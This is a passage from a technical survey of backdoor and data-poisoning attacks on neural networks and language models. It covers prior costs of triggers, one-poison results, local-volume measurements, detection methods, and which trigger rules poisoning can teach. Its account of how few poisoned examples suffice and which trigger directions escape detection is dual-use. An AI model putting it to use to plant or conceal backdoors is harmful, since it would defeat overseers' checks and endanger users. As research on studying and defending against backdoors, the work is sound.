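$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean input correct}) = \Phi(-1/\alpha)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $z$. The table also gives the prior cost, which compares classifiers that have the backdoor with those that don't, and the number of poisoned examples that would outweigh it. As in the film-review example, each poisoned example is worth 4.6 nats.

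| Trigger strength α | Share of classifiers with the backdoor | Negative log of that share | Prior cost | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 1 bit | 0.2 nats | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 3 bits | 1.7 nats | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 5 bits | 3.8 nats | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 22 bits | 15 nats | 4 |

With a strong trigger, most random classifiers have a backdoor. Suppose α = 10, and add a clean negative input with a score of −1. The trigger flips the positive input in 46% of random classifiers and the negative input in another 46%. It flips neither in the remaining 8%, where its weight is between −0.1 and 0.1. Random linear classifiers do not ignore unfamiliar features by default, so the intuition that a backdoor is less probable because it is an addition to a normal network does not hold for them.

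For a faint trigger (small α), the prior cost grows roughly as $1/(2\alpha^2)$, so halving the trigger's strength nearly quadruples the cost. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical MNIST digit, treated as a list of 784 numbers, has a length of about 9, and one pixel has a length of 1. A single-pixel trigger is therefore faint, with an α of about 1/9 and a prior cost of about 44 nats, or ten poisoned examples. A bright patch of three by three pixels has a length of 3 and a prior cost of about 7 nats, or two examples. These figures are for a linear classifier that only has to flip a typical input. Flipping inputs with a score three times as high would require three times the weight on the trigger, which would raise the cost accordingly.

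The width of the bell curve matters as much as the strength of the trigger. Halving the spread of the weights while keeping the clean score at 1 has the same effect as halving α. Engineers can narrow the curve during training by penalizing the squared weights, because this penalty acts like a bell-curve prior that gets narrower as the penalty gets heavier. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, used this method with several kinds of simple classifier on pairs of image classes. They gradually raised the importance of the poisoned examples from zero and measured how fast the loss on triggered test images fell.

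Heavily penalized classifiers learned the backdoor slowly or not at all, and for some settings they still classified clean images very accurately. Cinà and colleagues explain that a classifier's decision function must become considerably more complex to accommodate a backdoor, and a strong enough penalty prevents this. Most of their classifiers have a single best solution that training finds from any starting point, so the difference cannot be due to the optimizer's path. A prior can block a backdoor and leave the main task intact if the main task relies on stronger features than the trigger. These results count against the idea that a prior hardly ever stops a model from learning a pattern that fits the training data.

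The trigger rule in the linear example is crude, because a classifier with a large negative weight on the corner pixel reacts to anything bright in that corner. A rule that fired on one exact pattern and ignored similar ones would need a more complex classifier. A linear classifier also can't represent a backdoor that swaps both answers. The trigger would have to lower the score of positive inputs and raise the score of negative ones, but it adds the same amount to both, so the prior volume of that backdoor is zero. Yet the networks that Gu and colleagues trained learned a similar backdoor, which made them read each triggered digit as the next one up. Such backdoors have nonzero prior volume in a deeper network, but we can't work it out from the linear calculation.

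### Excess capacity

Whether a model can contain a backdoor at all is a simpler question than how much of its parameter space contains one. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, answer it using memorization capacity, the largest number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which a class of models can give arbitrary labels while still labeling the clean data correctly. They prove that a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the triggers in question, and impossible if it is zero.

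For a linear classifier, the capacity comes from directions that the clean data do not use. If inputs have $d$ features but the clean data occupy only $s$ dimensions, the capacity is at least $d - s$. If the clean data fill a solid region of the space, the capacity is zero, because any change to the weights that flips new inputs also flips some clean ones. More flexible models can have spare capacity even then. Manoj and Blum give the example of functions on a line segment that may switch between positive and negative more often than the task requires. Two spare switches are enough to give a single point the wrong label, which has no effect on accuracy.

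Their theorem also anticipated the near-constant count in language-model pretraining by four years. The number of poisoned examples that is sufficient for a backdoor is of the order of

$$\frac{V + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the allowed probability that the whole attempt fails, and $V$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula.

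For linear classifiers $V$ is $d + 1$, so with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and a failure rate of 10%, the formula gives about 7,900 poisoned examples, up to a constant factor, while the calculation with random weights gave ten for a single pixel. The formula gives a much higher number because it covers every learner that fits the training data perfectly, including one that picks the worst classifier consistent with the data. A prior gives most of those classifiers very little weight. The comparison is loose, since the ten examples only make a backdoor more probable than not for one typical input, but the prior in this case makes the backdoor easier to learn.

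Excess capacity alone is a poor measure of how improbable a backdoor is under the prior. It is the same for triggers of strength 10 and 0.2, although their prior costs were 0.2 nats and 15 nats respectively. Trigger strength matters when the weights must be small. Manoj and Blum consider data that a classifier can separate with a certain margin, so every clean input lies at least that far from the boundary between the classes. They prove that if the trigger moves inputs by no more than this margin, no classifier within a matching limit on the length of its weight vector can fit enough clean and poisoned examples with the required confidence. Such a limit is a prior that gives longer weight vectors zero probability, so this result agrees with the experiments of Cinà and colleagues.

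### One poisoned example

In August 2025, work that made a different assumption from Manoj and Blum's arrived at a much lower count of poisoned examples. Its revised version, *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), proves that a single poisoned example is enough in a linear classifier with a penalty on its squared weights, provided the example is strong enough. The case of an unused direction is short enough to work through.

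Let the poisoned example have strength $r$ in a direction that clean data do not use, and let $w$ again be the weight in that direction. Clean examples do not depend on $w$, so the only terms in the training objective that contain it are the penalty and the loss on the poisoned example:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + K\max(0,\; 1 - rw)$$

The constant $K$ sets how much a training example counts relative to the penalty. The loss is zero once the score $rw$ reaches 1. If $r$ is below $1/\sqrt{K}$, the minimum is at $w = Kr$ and the classifier fits the example only partly. Above that threshold, the minimum is at $w = 1/r$ and the classifier fits the example completely. The size of the clean dataset doesn't matter, and the classifier treats clean inputs exactly as it would have without the poison.

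This is the linear prior calculation in another form. The penalty $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$ is the negative logarithm of the bell curve, apart from a constant. At $w = 1/r$ it equals $1/(2r^2)$, the main term in the negative log prior probability of learning a faint trigger. The constant $K$ corresponds to the evidence from one example. With $k$ copies of the poisoned example, $K$ becomes $kK$, and the necessary trigger strength falls to $1/\sqrt{kK}$. With a hundred copies, the trigger can therefore be ten times fainter than with one.

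The theorem that one poisoned example is enough allows the trigger to be much stronger at test time than in training, by a factor as large as the highest score that any clean input can receive. Otherwise, the weight $w$ may be too small to overturn a confident answer. The result is also much weaker when clean data use the trigger's direction. If each of $n$ clean examples overlaps slightly with the trigger, they can all work against it, and the strength the poisoned example needs for the guarantee grows in proportion to $n$. With 10,000 clean examples and cosine similarities to the trigger of up to 0.1, the poisoned example would have to be about a thousand times as long as the longest clean input. Peinemann and colleagues found that much weaker examples worked on real data, so this worst case is pessimistic.

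The proof extends to networks with several layers if the layers are wide enough and training moves the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values. This is some evidence that the result for linear models does not depend on linearity. Because of the second condition, it is weaker evidence about networks that learn a detector for the trigger.

The same minimum explains why a stronger trigger in the training data can make a backdoor less effective. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) varied the trigger's strength in the training data but kept it fixed in the test data. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack success rate rose and then fell, while accuracy on clean images kept increasing. They proved this for linear models on bell-shaped clusters of data and saw the same pattern in ResNet-18, a common image network, with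 5% of the training data poisoned. In the one-example formula, the learned weight is $Kr$ below the threshold and $1/r$ above it, so it is largest when $r$ equals $1/\sqrt{K}$. Above the threshold, a stronger training trigger lets the classifier fit the poisoned example with a smaller weight, and the penalty favors the smallest weight that works. The resulting backdoor has a low prior cost, but a weaker trigger at test time barely changes the score. Flynn and colleagues also found that backdoors work best in directions in which the clean data vary least.

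### When clean data vary in the direction of the trigger

Most directions in real data are neither unused nor fully occupied. Seddik and Seddik solve a model of this intermediate case, in which clean inputs vary at random in every direction, including that of the trigger. Their learner is a single quadratic neuron:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + b$$

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second is the square of the input's component along a direction $u$, weighted by β, and $b$ is a constant. The neuron has no learned feature when β is zero, but it has a trigger detector when training can use β and $u$ points toward the trigger. Without poison the best value of β is zero, so only the poisoned examples cause training to make it nonzero.

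The two earlier scaling laws for trigger strength follow from how much error a backdoor adds on clean data. Suppose the clean inputs have a random spread of size $s$ in the trigger direction. A linear classifier needs a weight of about $1/\alpha$ to move the score by about 1. That weight also multiplies the random spread in the clean inputs, which shifts their scores by about $s/\alpha$ and adds a squared error proportional to $(s/\alpha)^2$. The detector adds less error because it squares its input. It needs a β of about $2/\alpha^2$, which shifts clean scores by about $(s/\alpha)^2$ and adds a squared error proportional to $(s/\alpha)^4$.

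The backdoor gives a net benefit when its gain on the poisoned examples exceeds its loss on the clean ones. For a small poison fraction π, $\pi\alpha^2$ must exceed some constant in the linear case, and $\pi\alpha^4$ must exceed some constant with the detector. The necessary trigger strength α therefore scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$ in the linear case and as $\pi^{-1/4}$ with the detector, so a hundredfold cut in π requires a trigger 10 times stronger without feature learning and about 3.2 times stronger with it.

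The exact solution confirms both exponents, and so do simulations on data drawn from Gaussian distributions with the means and variances of real images. The simulations covered poison fractions from 1% to 36%. For data modeled on the digits 3 and 8, with 1% poison and the same trigger, the attack success rate was 97% with the detector and 15% without it. Ordinary networks could also be backdoored with weaker triggers when they learned features than when training left their features nearly fixed.

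The model makes the detector easier to find than it would be in practice, because Seddik and Seddik point $u$ at the trigger in advance. When they trained $u$ by gradient descent as well, it reached 60% to 95% of the best possible alignment, whereas a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost useless. The model therefore describes the evidence for and against a detector that already has roughly the right form. It contains no prior over weights, since it has unlimited data and no penalty. It also does not describe how long gradient descent takes to build the detector.

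The link that Seddik and Seddik draw to the near-constant number of poisoned examples needed in language-model pretraining is weaker than they suggest. In their model, the attack success rate depends on the trigger strength and the poison fraction, so adding clean data weakens the backdoor if the trigger and the number of poisoned examples stay the same. For example, suppose the best classifier for a task is 93% accurate and the trigger is five times as large as the random spread of the clean data. Their formula for small poison fractions then gives a success rate of about 77% with 1% poison, 16% with 0.1%, and just over 7% with 0.01%. Without any poison, the classifier gets 6.7% of these inputs wrong.

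In the language models, 250 poisoned documents with the same kind of trigger were enough at every size, even though the poisoned share of the training tokens fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. In the quadratic neuron, a drop that large would require a trigger 2.2 times stronger, even with feature learning. At a fixed trigger strength, the neuron needs a fixed fraction of poison. The number of poisoned examples would then have to grow in proportion to the clean data, which is the older assumption that the pretraining experiment overturned.

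The two cases differ in the threshold from the posterior-odds formula, $(C + mc)/g$, where $c$ is the fit, in nats, that a backdoor loses on each of the $m$ clean examples. In the quadratic neuron, $c$ is positive because clean inputs vary in the trigger direction and the detector responds slightly to all of them. With enough clean data, $mc$ dominates, and only the fraction of poisoned examples matters. If the trigger lies in a direction that clean inputs don't use, $c$ is zero and the threshold is a fixed number of poisoned examples.

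A rare string in text is much closer to an unused direction than to one full of random variation. Seddik and Seddik's formula covers this case, because the trigger strength it requires shrinks toward zero as the clean variation in the trigger direction disappears. (Their text describes the effect of variance the other way round, but the formula is clear and agrees with what Flynn and colleagues found.) Feature learning may also help more than the quadratic neuron analysis shows. By the same arithmetic as before, a detector that raised its input to the power $p$ would disturb clean scores by only $(s/\alpha)^p$, and the necessary trigger strength would grow as $\pi^{-1/(2p)}$, which is nearly constant for large $p$. This would restore the link to language models, but that analysis does not prove it.

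### Flat directions in pretraining

A theory of pretraining from the same month, September 2026, also leads to unused directions, though it concerns random corruption rather than backdoors. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) randomly corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured how much worse the language models became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law, $\varepsilon^a$, where the exponent $a$ was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

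A smooth model of training cannot produce such an exponent. Suppose a model without poison sits at the bottom of a valley in the clean loss. A small share of poison shifts the parameters by about

$$\theta_\varepsilon - \theta_0 \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} p$$

where $p$ is the additional gradient from the poisoned text and $H$ is the curvature of the valley. Near the bottom, the loss grows with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. This is also why poison barely changes clean accuracy in Seddik and Seddik's model.

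For a backdoor, the shift in the parameters matters more than the damage. If the shift is proportional to ε, so is the response to a fixed trigger, and the backdoor fades as clean data dilute the poison. The derivation assumes that the valley curves upward in every direction. In an unused direction the clean loss is flat, so the formula breaks down because it would divide by a curvature of zero. The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed in language models is therefore a sign that their backdoors lie in directions where the clean loss is flat or almost flat, which the quadratic neuron does not have.

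Halder and colleagues obtain fractional exponents when rare, extreme examples carry much of the information and a cutoff limits how much any one example can contribute. In their solvable model, the exponent depends on how the amount of data compares with the number of parameters. For one choice of how rare the extreme examples are, the exponent is 0.6 when data and parameters grow together and about 1.33 when data are plentiful. So a single exponent measured in small runs is a poor guide to how much damage poison would do in a larger one.

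They hypothesize, with some numerical support, that limited training time acts as the cutoff in real pretraining. A language model's loss has many nearly flat directions, and gradient descent moves along them so slowly that training ends before the parameters reach the minimum. If this also holds for backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed would depend on how far each one moves the parameters in a nearly flat direction. A backdoor with a prior cost of a few dozen nats could then still take a hundred documents to learn.

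## Measured parameter-space volumes of poisoned networks

In the linear classifier, the prior probability of a backdoor depended on a single weight, so it could be calculated exactly from a bell curve. No such formula exists for a deep network with millions of interacting weights, but researchers can estimate a trained network's local volume, which is the total prior probability of nearby parameter settings that behave almost the same way. Three studies found that networks that learned from poisoned data to misclassify ordinary images usually have a smaller local volume than normal networks. None of the studies used a trigger, so they do not show that networks with a backdoor have a smaller volume.

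### Estimating a volume from random directions

The method comes from Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*. Start at the trained network's parameters and choose a random direction. Move in that direction until the network's behavior has changed by more than a set amount, record the distance, and repeat for many other directions. If the network has $n$ parameters and $r(u)$ is the distance in direction $u$, the volume is

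$$V = \omega_n\, \mathbb{E}_u\left[r(u)^n\right]$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1. In two dimensions, this is the familiar $\pi r^2$, with $r^2$ averaged over all directions because the shape need not be a circle. The formula covers only the settings that one can reach in a straight line without leaving the region.

Huang and colleagues placed the region's edge at the point where the average training loss rose above 0.1. Scherlis and Belrose used a stricter limit based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The network's output probabilities could diverge from the original network's by at most 0.01 nats on average. This limit doesn't use correct labels, so it depends only on the network's behavior.

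Scherlis and Belrose also weighted every point by the distribution used to initialize the network. Without this weighting, the volume can be infinite. For example, several pixels are blank in all the handwritten digits they used for measurement, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the network's answers. With the weighting, the result is the probability that a random initialization lands in the region. It is a lower bound on the behavior's total prior volume, because other regions of parameter space may produce the same behavior.

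Scherlis and Belrose estimate this probability at about 1 in $10^{3.6 \times 10^8}$ for the 31-million-parameter version of Pythia. Its negative logarithm is about 830 million nats, compared with dozens of nats in the linear calculation and a few thousand in the estimates for language models.

### Why the estimates are too low

Raising a distance to the power of a million makes the average depend almost entirely on the longest distances, which random sampling hardly ever finds. For example, an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 100 units along the other half has $10^{1000}$ times the volume of the unit ball. A random direction has components along the short axes, so it reaches the boundary after about 1.4 units. A typical sample gives a volume ratio of about $10^{150}$, which is too low by 850 orders of magnitude. The formula is correct on average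 only because it includes very rare directions that point almost entirely along the long axes, and no practical number of samples would include one.

Large overestimates of the volume are very unlikely. Scherlis and Belrose show that the chance of overestimating it by a factor of $10^m$ is at most $10^{-m}$. So when two versions of the method give different answers for the same network, the larger one is almost certainly closer to the truth.

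Preconditioning reduces the error by sampling more often in flat directions, in which the network's behavior changes slowly, and then correcting for the uneven sampling. In the 1,000-dimensional example, someone who knew which axes were long could rescale them so that the region became a ball, and a single sample would then give the exact volume. For real networks, Scherlis and Belrose used the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps for each parameter during training. A low average suggests a flat direction. This method raised the estimates more than taking extra samples could have.

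Preconditioning with the full matrix of curvatures hardly helped in a small test network, although in theory it should work better. Scherlis and Belrose have no firm explanation for this.

They also say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. A rough check suggests that the estimated volume for Pythia is still much too low. It corresponds to about 38 bits per parameter, but a single-precision number takes up only 32 bits, and a copy of the network in that format behaves the same. Part of the excess may come from parameters that training moved to values with little probability under the initialization distribution.

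### Networks trained to misclassify ordinary images

Huang and colleagues wanted to know why training so rarely finds networks that fit the training data perfectly but fail on new data. To produce such networks, they added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of ordinary images. They used photographs of house numbers and the image network ResNet-18. The normal and poisoned networks both classified every training image correctly, but the normal one classified 97.1% of the test images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%.

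The regions around the normal networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude (23,000 nats) larger. When the team varied the weight of the added term, volume and test accuracy fell together.

A small difference in width can produce a gap of this size. In a network with 270,000 parameters, about the size of the ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues describe, a region about 8% narrower in every direction has a volume 10,000 orders of magnitude smaller. Comparing two networks therefore works only if the method underestimates both volumes by nearly the same factor, which it may not do if one region is more elongated than the other.

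A simpler task, classifying points on a plane, suggests why the poisoned regions are small. The normal network's boundary between the two classes stayed well away from the training points, while the poisoned network's boundary passed close to nearly all of them and left many on small islands surrounded by the other class. A slight change to the poisoned network's weights moves the boundary across some of these points, so the loss rises after a short distance in almost any direction.

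Scherlis and Belrose repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt, an image network with 3.4 million parameters, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, both with and without preconditioning. The estimated probabilities for these networks have exponents in the millions, so a 1% difference in the exponent is at least 10,000 orders of magnitude. The difference was detectable without the poisoned images, on other held-out images and even on clean training images that both networks classified equally well.

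For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, around when its losses on the poisoned images and on ordinary validation images diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the added term at first only slows learning, and a network that has learned less has a larger volume. Later, the network overfits and its volume falls below that of the normal network. A comparison at a single point in training could therefore have given either result.

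In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 6,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and added mislabeled images as poison. Poison equal to about 3% of the original training data was enough to make the regions of parameter space noticeably smaller. A few CIFAR-10 runs with little poison did not follow this pattern, which the team attributes to numerical error and the network's low accuracy on that dataset.

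Correctly labeled images also shrink the volume, though by less than the same number of mislabeled ones. Fan and colleagues trained networks on up to 60,000 MNIST digits and measured their volumes using the loss on the same 60 digits. The networks trained on more data had smaller volumes, even though they generalized far better. When networks were trained on modular arithmetic, the volume kept shrinking between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, while test accuracy rose dramatically. Earlier research suggests that networks trained on this task eventually learn a fairly simple algorithm. A small local volume therefore suggests that the parameters have to be precise, which can be true of good and bad solutions, and even of simple ones.

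A backdoored network has learned something extra, so its volume might be smaller than a clean network's even if backdoors in particular are not improbable. A fair control would be a network that had learned an equally large but harmless addition from the same number of examples.

The bigger problem is that the three studies used label poisoning, not trigger poisoning. Nothing in an image indicates that the network should misclassify it, so the network has to memorize the exceptions more or less one by one. With a trigger, it can learn a single rule instead, as in the film-review example.

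The small volumes of label-poisoned networks are evidence that networks that memorize their training examples occupy little of parameter space. They don't show how much volume is occupied by networks that learn a trigger rule. They may help explain why networks learn backdoors so readily, since the less volume memorization occupies, the more the prior favors the trigger rule.

### Can the evidence pay for the lost volume?

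If training samples from the Bayesian posterior, it should arrive at a network with a smaller prior volume only if the network's better fit to the data makes up for the difference. This can be tested without a trigger. If the measured loss of volume exceeds the largest possible gain in likelihood, and training finds the network anyway, then either the volume estimates are wrong or training does not sample from the posterior.

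The house-number networks pass this test easily. If the normal network gives the correct label a probability of 99.99% on each image in the poison set, the poisoned network gains about 9.2 nats per image by avoiding that label. At that rate, 2,500 images would offset the gap of 23,000 nats, and Huang and colleagues had 531,000 extra images available for this purpose. But the gap may be larger than 23,000 nats, and their loss function lets a poisoned image count for more or less than an ordinary one, so this result only weakly supports the Bayesian view.

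The results of Fan and colleagues for correctly labeled data allow a stricter test. In their MNIST network, the longest distance in any sampled direction shrank with the number of training images $D$ in proportion to $D^{-0.1835}$. Between 60 and 60,000 images, it fell by a factor of about 3.55. The network has two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, which makes about 235,000 parameters. The loss of volume is then

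$$235{,}000 \times \ln 3.55 \approx 298{,}000 \text{ nats}$$

A better fit to the data cannot offset this. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% loses ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per image, so even a perfect fit to all 60,000 images gains only 138,000 nats over it. If training sampled from the posterior and these volumes were right, it should have produced a network that had learned much less and made uncertain predictions. Instead, it produced one that classifies 97.7% of new digits correctly.

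The problem more likely lies in the estimates, whose size depends heavily on technical choices. Fan and colleagues normally scaled each step to the size of the weights in the layer. Without this scaling, the exponent is −0.0863 and the loss of volume falls to 140,000 nats, almost exactly the largest possible gain. If the loss limit is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the loss of volume rises to 430,000 nats. The method also measures one region at a time, and many small regions with similar behavior could together have a large prior volume. Fan and colleagues use this argument to explain why training sometimes found regions that were not the largest available.

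The contradiction therefore does not refute the Bayesian-sampling view, but it does mean that these measured volumes cannot be expected to give a sensible answer in the posterior-odds formula. They may still reliably show which of two networks has the larger volume, even when the size of the difference in nats is unreliable.

### Networks with a real trigger

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the local volume or the local learning coefficient of a network with a known backdoor and trigger. The local learning coefficient is a related measure of complexity that describes how quickly the volume shrinks as the limit on the loss decreases. But researchers have studied the curvature of the loss around such networks and how the networks respond to small random changes in their parameters.

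Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, found that the loss curves more sharply around backdoored networks than around clean ones. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of backdoor and tracked the curvature in the direction where it was greatest. After about 100 passes through the data, this curvature was much higher with each kind of backdoor than in a clean network. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reported the same difference when curvature was measured only on clean training data.

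Steeper curvature sounds like smaller volume, but the steepest direction has little influence on the volume. If the region is shaped like a bowl with curvatures $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, then

$$\log V = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \lambda_i$$

A tenfold increase in the largest curvature therefore reduces the log volume by only 1.15 nats, while a 1% increase in the curvature of each of a million flat directions reduces it by about 5,000 nats. Measuring only the steepest direction would not detect the second change. Karim and colleagues also found that the sum of all the curvatures was higher, but a few steep directions can dominate that sum.

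Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, argue that backdoors lie mostly in the flat directions. They made small random changes to the parameters of backdoored networks and recorded how the loss on each input changed. The losses on clean inputs tended to rise and fall together, while those on triggered inputs moved more independently. In language models, they could use this difference to identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, even when the trigger was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer.

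Their explanation is that a backdoor must leave behavior on clean inputs unchanged, so training has to build it from parameter changes that hardly affect the clean loss. They checked this in a toy model and acknowledge that, in real networks, these changes are not completely separate from those that affect the clean loss.

This is hard to reconcile with steeper curvature on clean data. The amount of poison may partly explain the discrepancy. Karim and colleagues poisoned 10% of their CIFAR-10 images, and their backdoored networks were 1 to 7 percentage points less accurate on clean data than the clean network, so those backdoors evidently interfered with the main task. In language-model pretraining, the poisoned examples made up a far smaller share of the data and the backdoors barely changed benchmark scores, so flat directions seem to describe those backdoors better.

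If Keenan and colleagues are right, a local volume measured only on clean inputs could miss a backdoor entirely. Someone could change the weights of the trigger detector until the backdoor stopped working, and the network's behavior on clean inputs would stay within the allowed limit. The region around the backdoored network would then include networks without the backdoor, so its volume would give almost no information about how unlikely the backdoor is under the prior. A useful measurement would also have to check for changes in behavior on triggered inputs.

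In the closest existing test, EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, applied the method to language models from a benchmark for detecting deliberately misaligned models. Random changes to the weights affected the misaligned models slightly less on average than the aligned ones, which implies that the misaligned models have a slightly larger local volume. The difference was too unreliable to tell the two groups apart.

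The group also tried to detect anomalous inputs by computing a separate volume for each input and flagging those with small volumes. This method scored 0.38, which is worse than chance (0.5).

In separate experiments, EleutherAI tested whether local volume reflects a network's inductive biases. Earlier work had found that randomly initialized networks with more layers or larger weights compute more complex functions, so the group expected them to have smaller volumes, but they did not. In trained networks, two designs with similar volumes differed in how often they learned to generalize on modular addition. The group has since stopped this line of research.

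Even with the right inputs, subtracting one log-volume estimate from another could not reveal a difference as small as 100 nats, because individual samples of a network's local volume differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. The earlier calculations estimated that a simple trigger lowers the log prior probability by between a fraction of a nat and about 100 nats.

It would be better to estimate the ratio of the two volumes directly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest thermodynamic integration as a slower but potentially more accurate way to measure volumes. It moves through a series of intermediate distributions over parameters and adds up the small changes between them. For a backdoor, the series could begin with networks that fit the clean data and gradually require the triggered behavior as well. The total would estimate how improbable the backdoor is under the prior, among networks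 that already do the main task, without measuring either volume separately.

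## Trigger rules that poisoning can teach and rules it cannot

We can indirectly gauge how improbable a deep network's prior makes a trigger by keeping the behavior fixed and making the trigger rule harder until training no longer finds it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) did this with language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models largely learned a rule about the sum of 16 numbers. When the rule multiplied each number by part of a secret key before summing, the models memorized most of the training examples and performed at chance on everything else. The examples contained more than enough information to identify the key, so the failure must come from the prior or from the way training searches.

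### Planting a backdoor means learning its trigger rule

Kaneko started by asking whether a poisoner could plant a backdoor whose trigger works like a digital signature, so that only the poisoner can produce triggers and nobody who studies the network can reconstruct the rule. Kaneko's lemma rules this out if the network's only information about the rule comes from the labels of training examples.

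Poisoning cannot plant a trigger rule that no efficient method can learn from examples, because a network with a working backdoor is itself a classifier for the rule. Suppose a poisoner has a list of inputs, each marked as triggered or not, and pairs every triggered one with a fixed response. If the backdoor works, the trained network gives this response to nearly all new triggered inputs and to hardly any others. We can therefore classify a new input by checking whether the network gives the response, and the classifier's mistakes are exactly the backdoor's misses and false alarms. A defender with an equally long list of marked inputs could train the same classifier in the same computing time, and so recover any rule that poisoning can plant.

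Backdoor experiments measure how many poisoned examples a network needs to learn a trigger rule. The lemma shows that this is the number it needs to learn the rule as an ordinary classification task, so the theory of learning from examples applies directly. The lemma is close to a restatement of definitions, and it leaves open which rules training can learn. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies the link between learning and defense for attackers who can alter the model however they like.

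Kaneko's lemma does not apply to such attackers. Kaneko cites earlier work that compiled cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. Some settings of the weights therefore implement these backdoors, even if training on labeled examples would never produce them.

### Two rules about sixteen numbers

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, written out as text. Kaneko mixed these lists with nine times as many ordinary chat examples. Both trigger rules multiply each number by a weight, add up the products, and take the remainder after division by 1,024. The input is triggered if the remainder is at least 512:

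$$(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \;\ge\; 512$$

In the sum rule, every weight is 1. For example, if a list had only three numbers, 700, 200 and 300, they would add up to 1,200, leaving a remainder of 176, so the list would not be triggered. Changing the 300 to 700 would give 1,600 and a remainder of 576, so the new list would be triggered. In the key rule, the weights are 16 random numbers from 0 to 1,023, which Kaneko used to label the examples but never showed to the models. Each rule applies to half of all lists.

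Kaneko fine-tuned four open models (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 triggered lists, always with the same short phrase as the backdoor response. To simulate a defender, Kaneko also trained models on the same labels to answer, yes or no, whether a list was triggered. The table gives the range across pairs of models, averaged over the four training set sizes.

| Measure | Sum rule | Key rule |
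|---|---|---|
| Backdoor response to new triggered lists | 69–84% | 47–53% |
| Accuracy of the yes-or-no classifier on new lists | 65–85% | 47–53% |
| Backdoor response to triggered lists from training | 93–100% | 89–96% |

Models with 70 and 72 billion parameters did slightly better on the sum rule. On the key rule, they memorized slightly more of the poisoned examples but were still at chance on new lists, so they too had only memorized the examples.

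The averages obscure how quickly the models learned the sum rule. If Llama's classifier was at chance with 10 triggered lists, it must have reached at least 90% with 100 to average 85%. This is remarkable because someone who knows 15 of the 16 numbers can still only guess whether a list is triggered. A model has to combine all 16, and it probably learned to add during pretraining, since 100 examples seem too few to teach it. The result is therefore better evidence about the pull toward a pretrained model than about the prior at random initialization.

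### Why one set of weights is easier than another

Kaneko describes the two rules as differing only in whether the weights are public or secret. That can't affect training, because the model receives only labels in both cases. A random key would be as hard to learn if it were published as if it were kept secret. The difference between the rules must therefore lie in the weights themselves.

A rough calculation suggests that the key rule is a far more jagged function of its input than the sum rule. The sum of 16 random numbers from 0 to 1,023 usually falls within a range about 4,700 wide, and the sum rule's answer switches every 512, so it switches about 9 times. For the key rule, counting weights above 512 as negative leaves the remainder unchanged. The weighted total then typically varies over a range of about 1.4 million, so the answer switches about 2,700 times.

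Neural networks have trouble with such functions even when there is only one input. Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic*, trained small networks on a sawtooth wave, which rises steadily and drops back at regular intervals. When they drew its frequency from a wide enough range, the networks did no better than always guessing the average. They also proved that the gradient contains less information about the frequency as that range grows.

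A learner with no preference among the $2^{160}$ possible sets of weights would have found both rules equally hard, but these models had a strong preference. This counts against the idea that training produces whatever narrow behavior the data reward, because the data rewarded the key rule just as consistently as the sum rule. But it doesn't show where the preference comes from, because a jagged function is hard to reach by gradient descent and is also complex, so a simplicity-biased prior gives it little volume.

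### What the examples could have revealed

As an illustration, each of the 16 weights has 1,024 possible values, or 10 bits, so specifying a key takes 160 bits, or 111 nats. The largest training sets contained at least 10,000 labeled lists, and probably about twice as many, since half of all lists are untriggered.

Nearly every wrong key gives the right label for only about half of all lists. Each label therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys, and after 200 labels the true key is almost certainly the only one left. The models had at least 50 times as many labels. That is enough to determine the key, but nobody could find it by trying all $2^{160}$ keys in turn.

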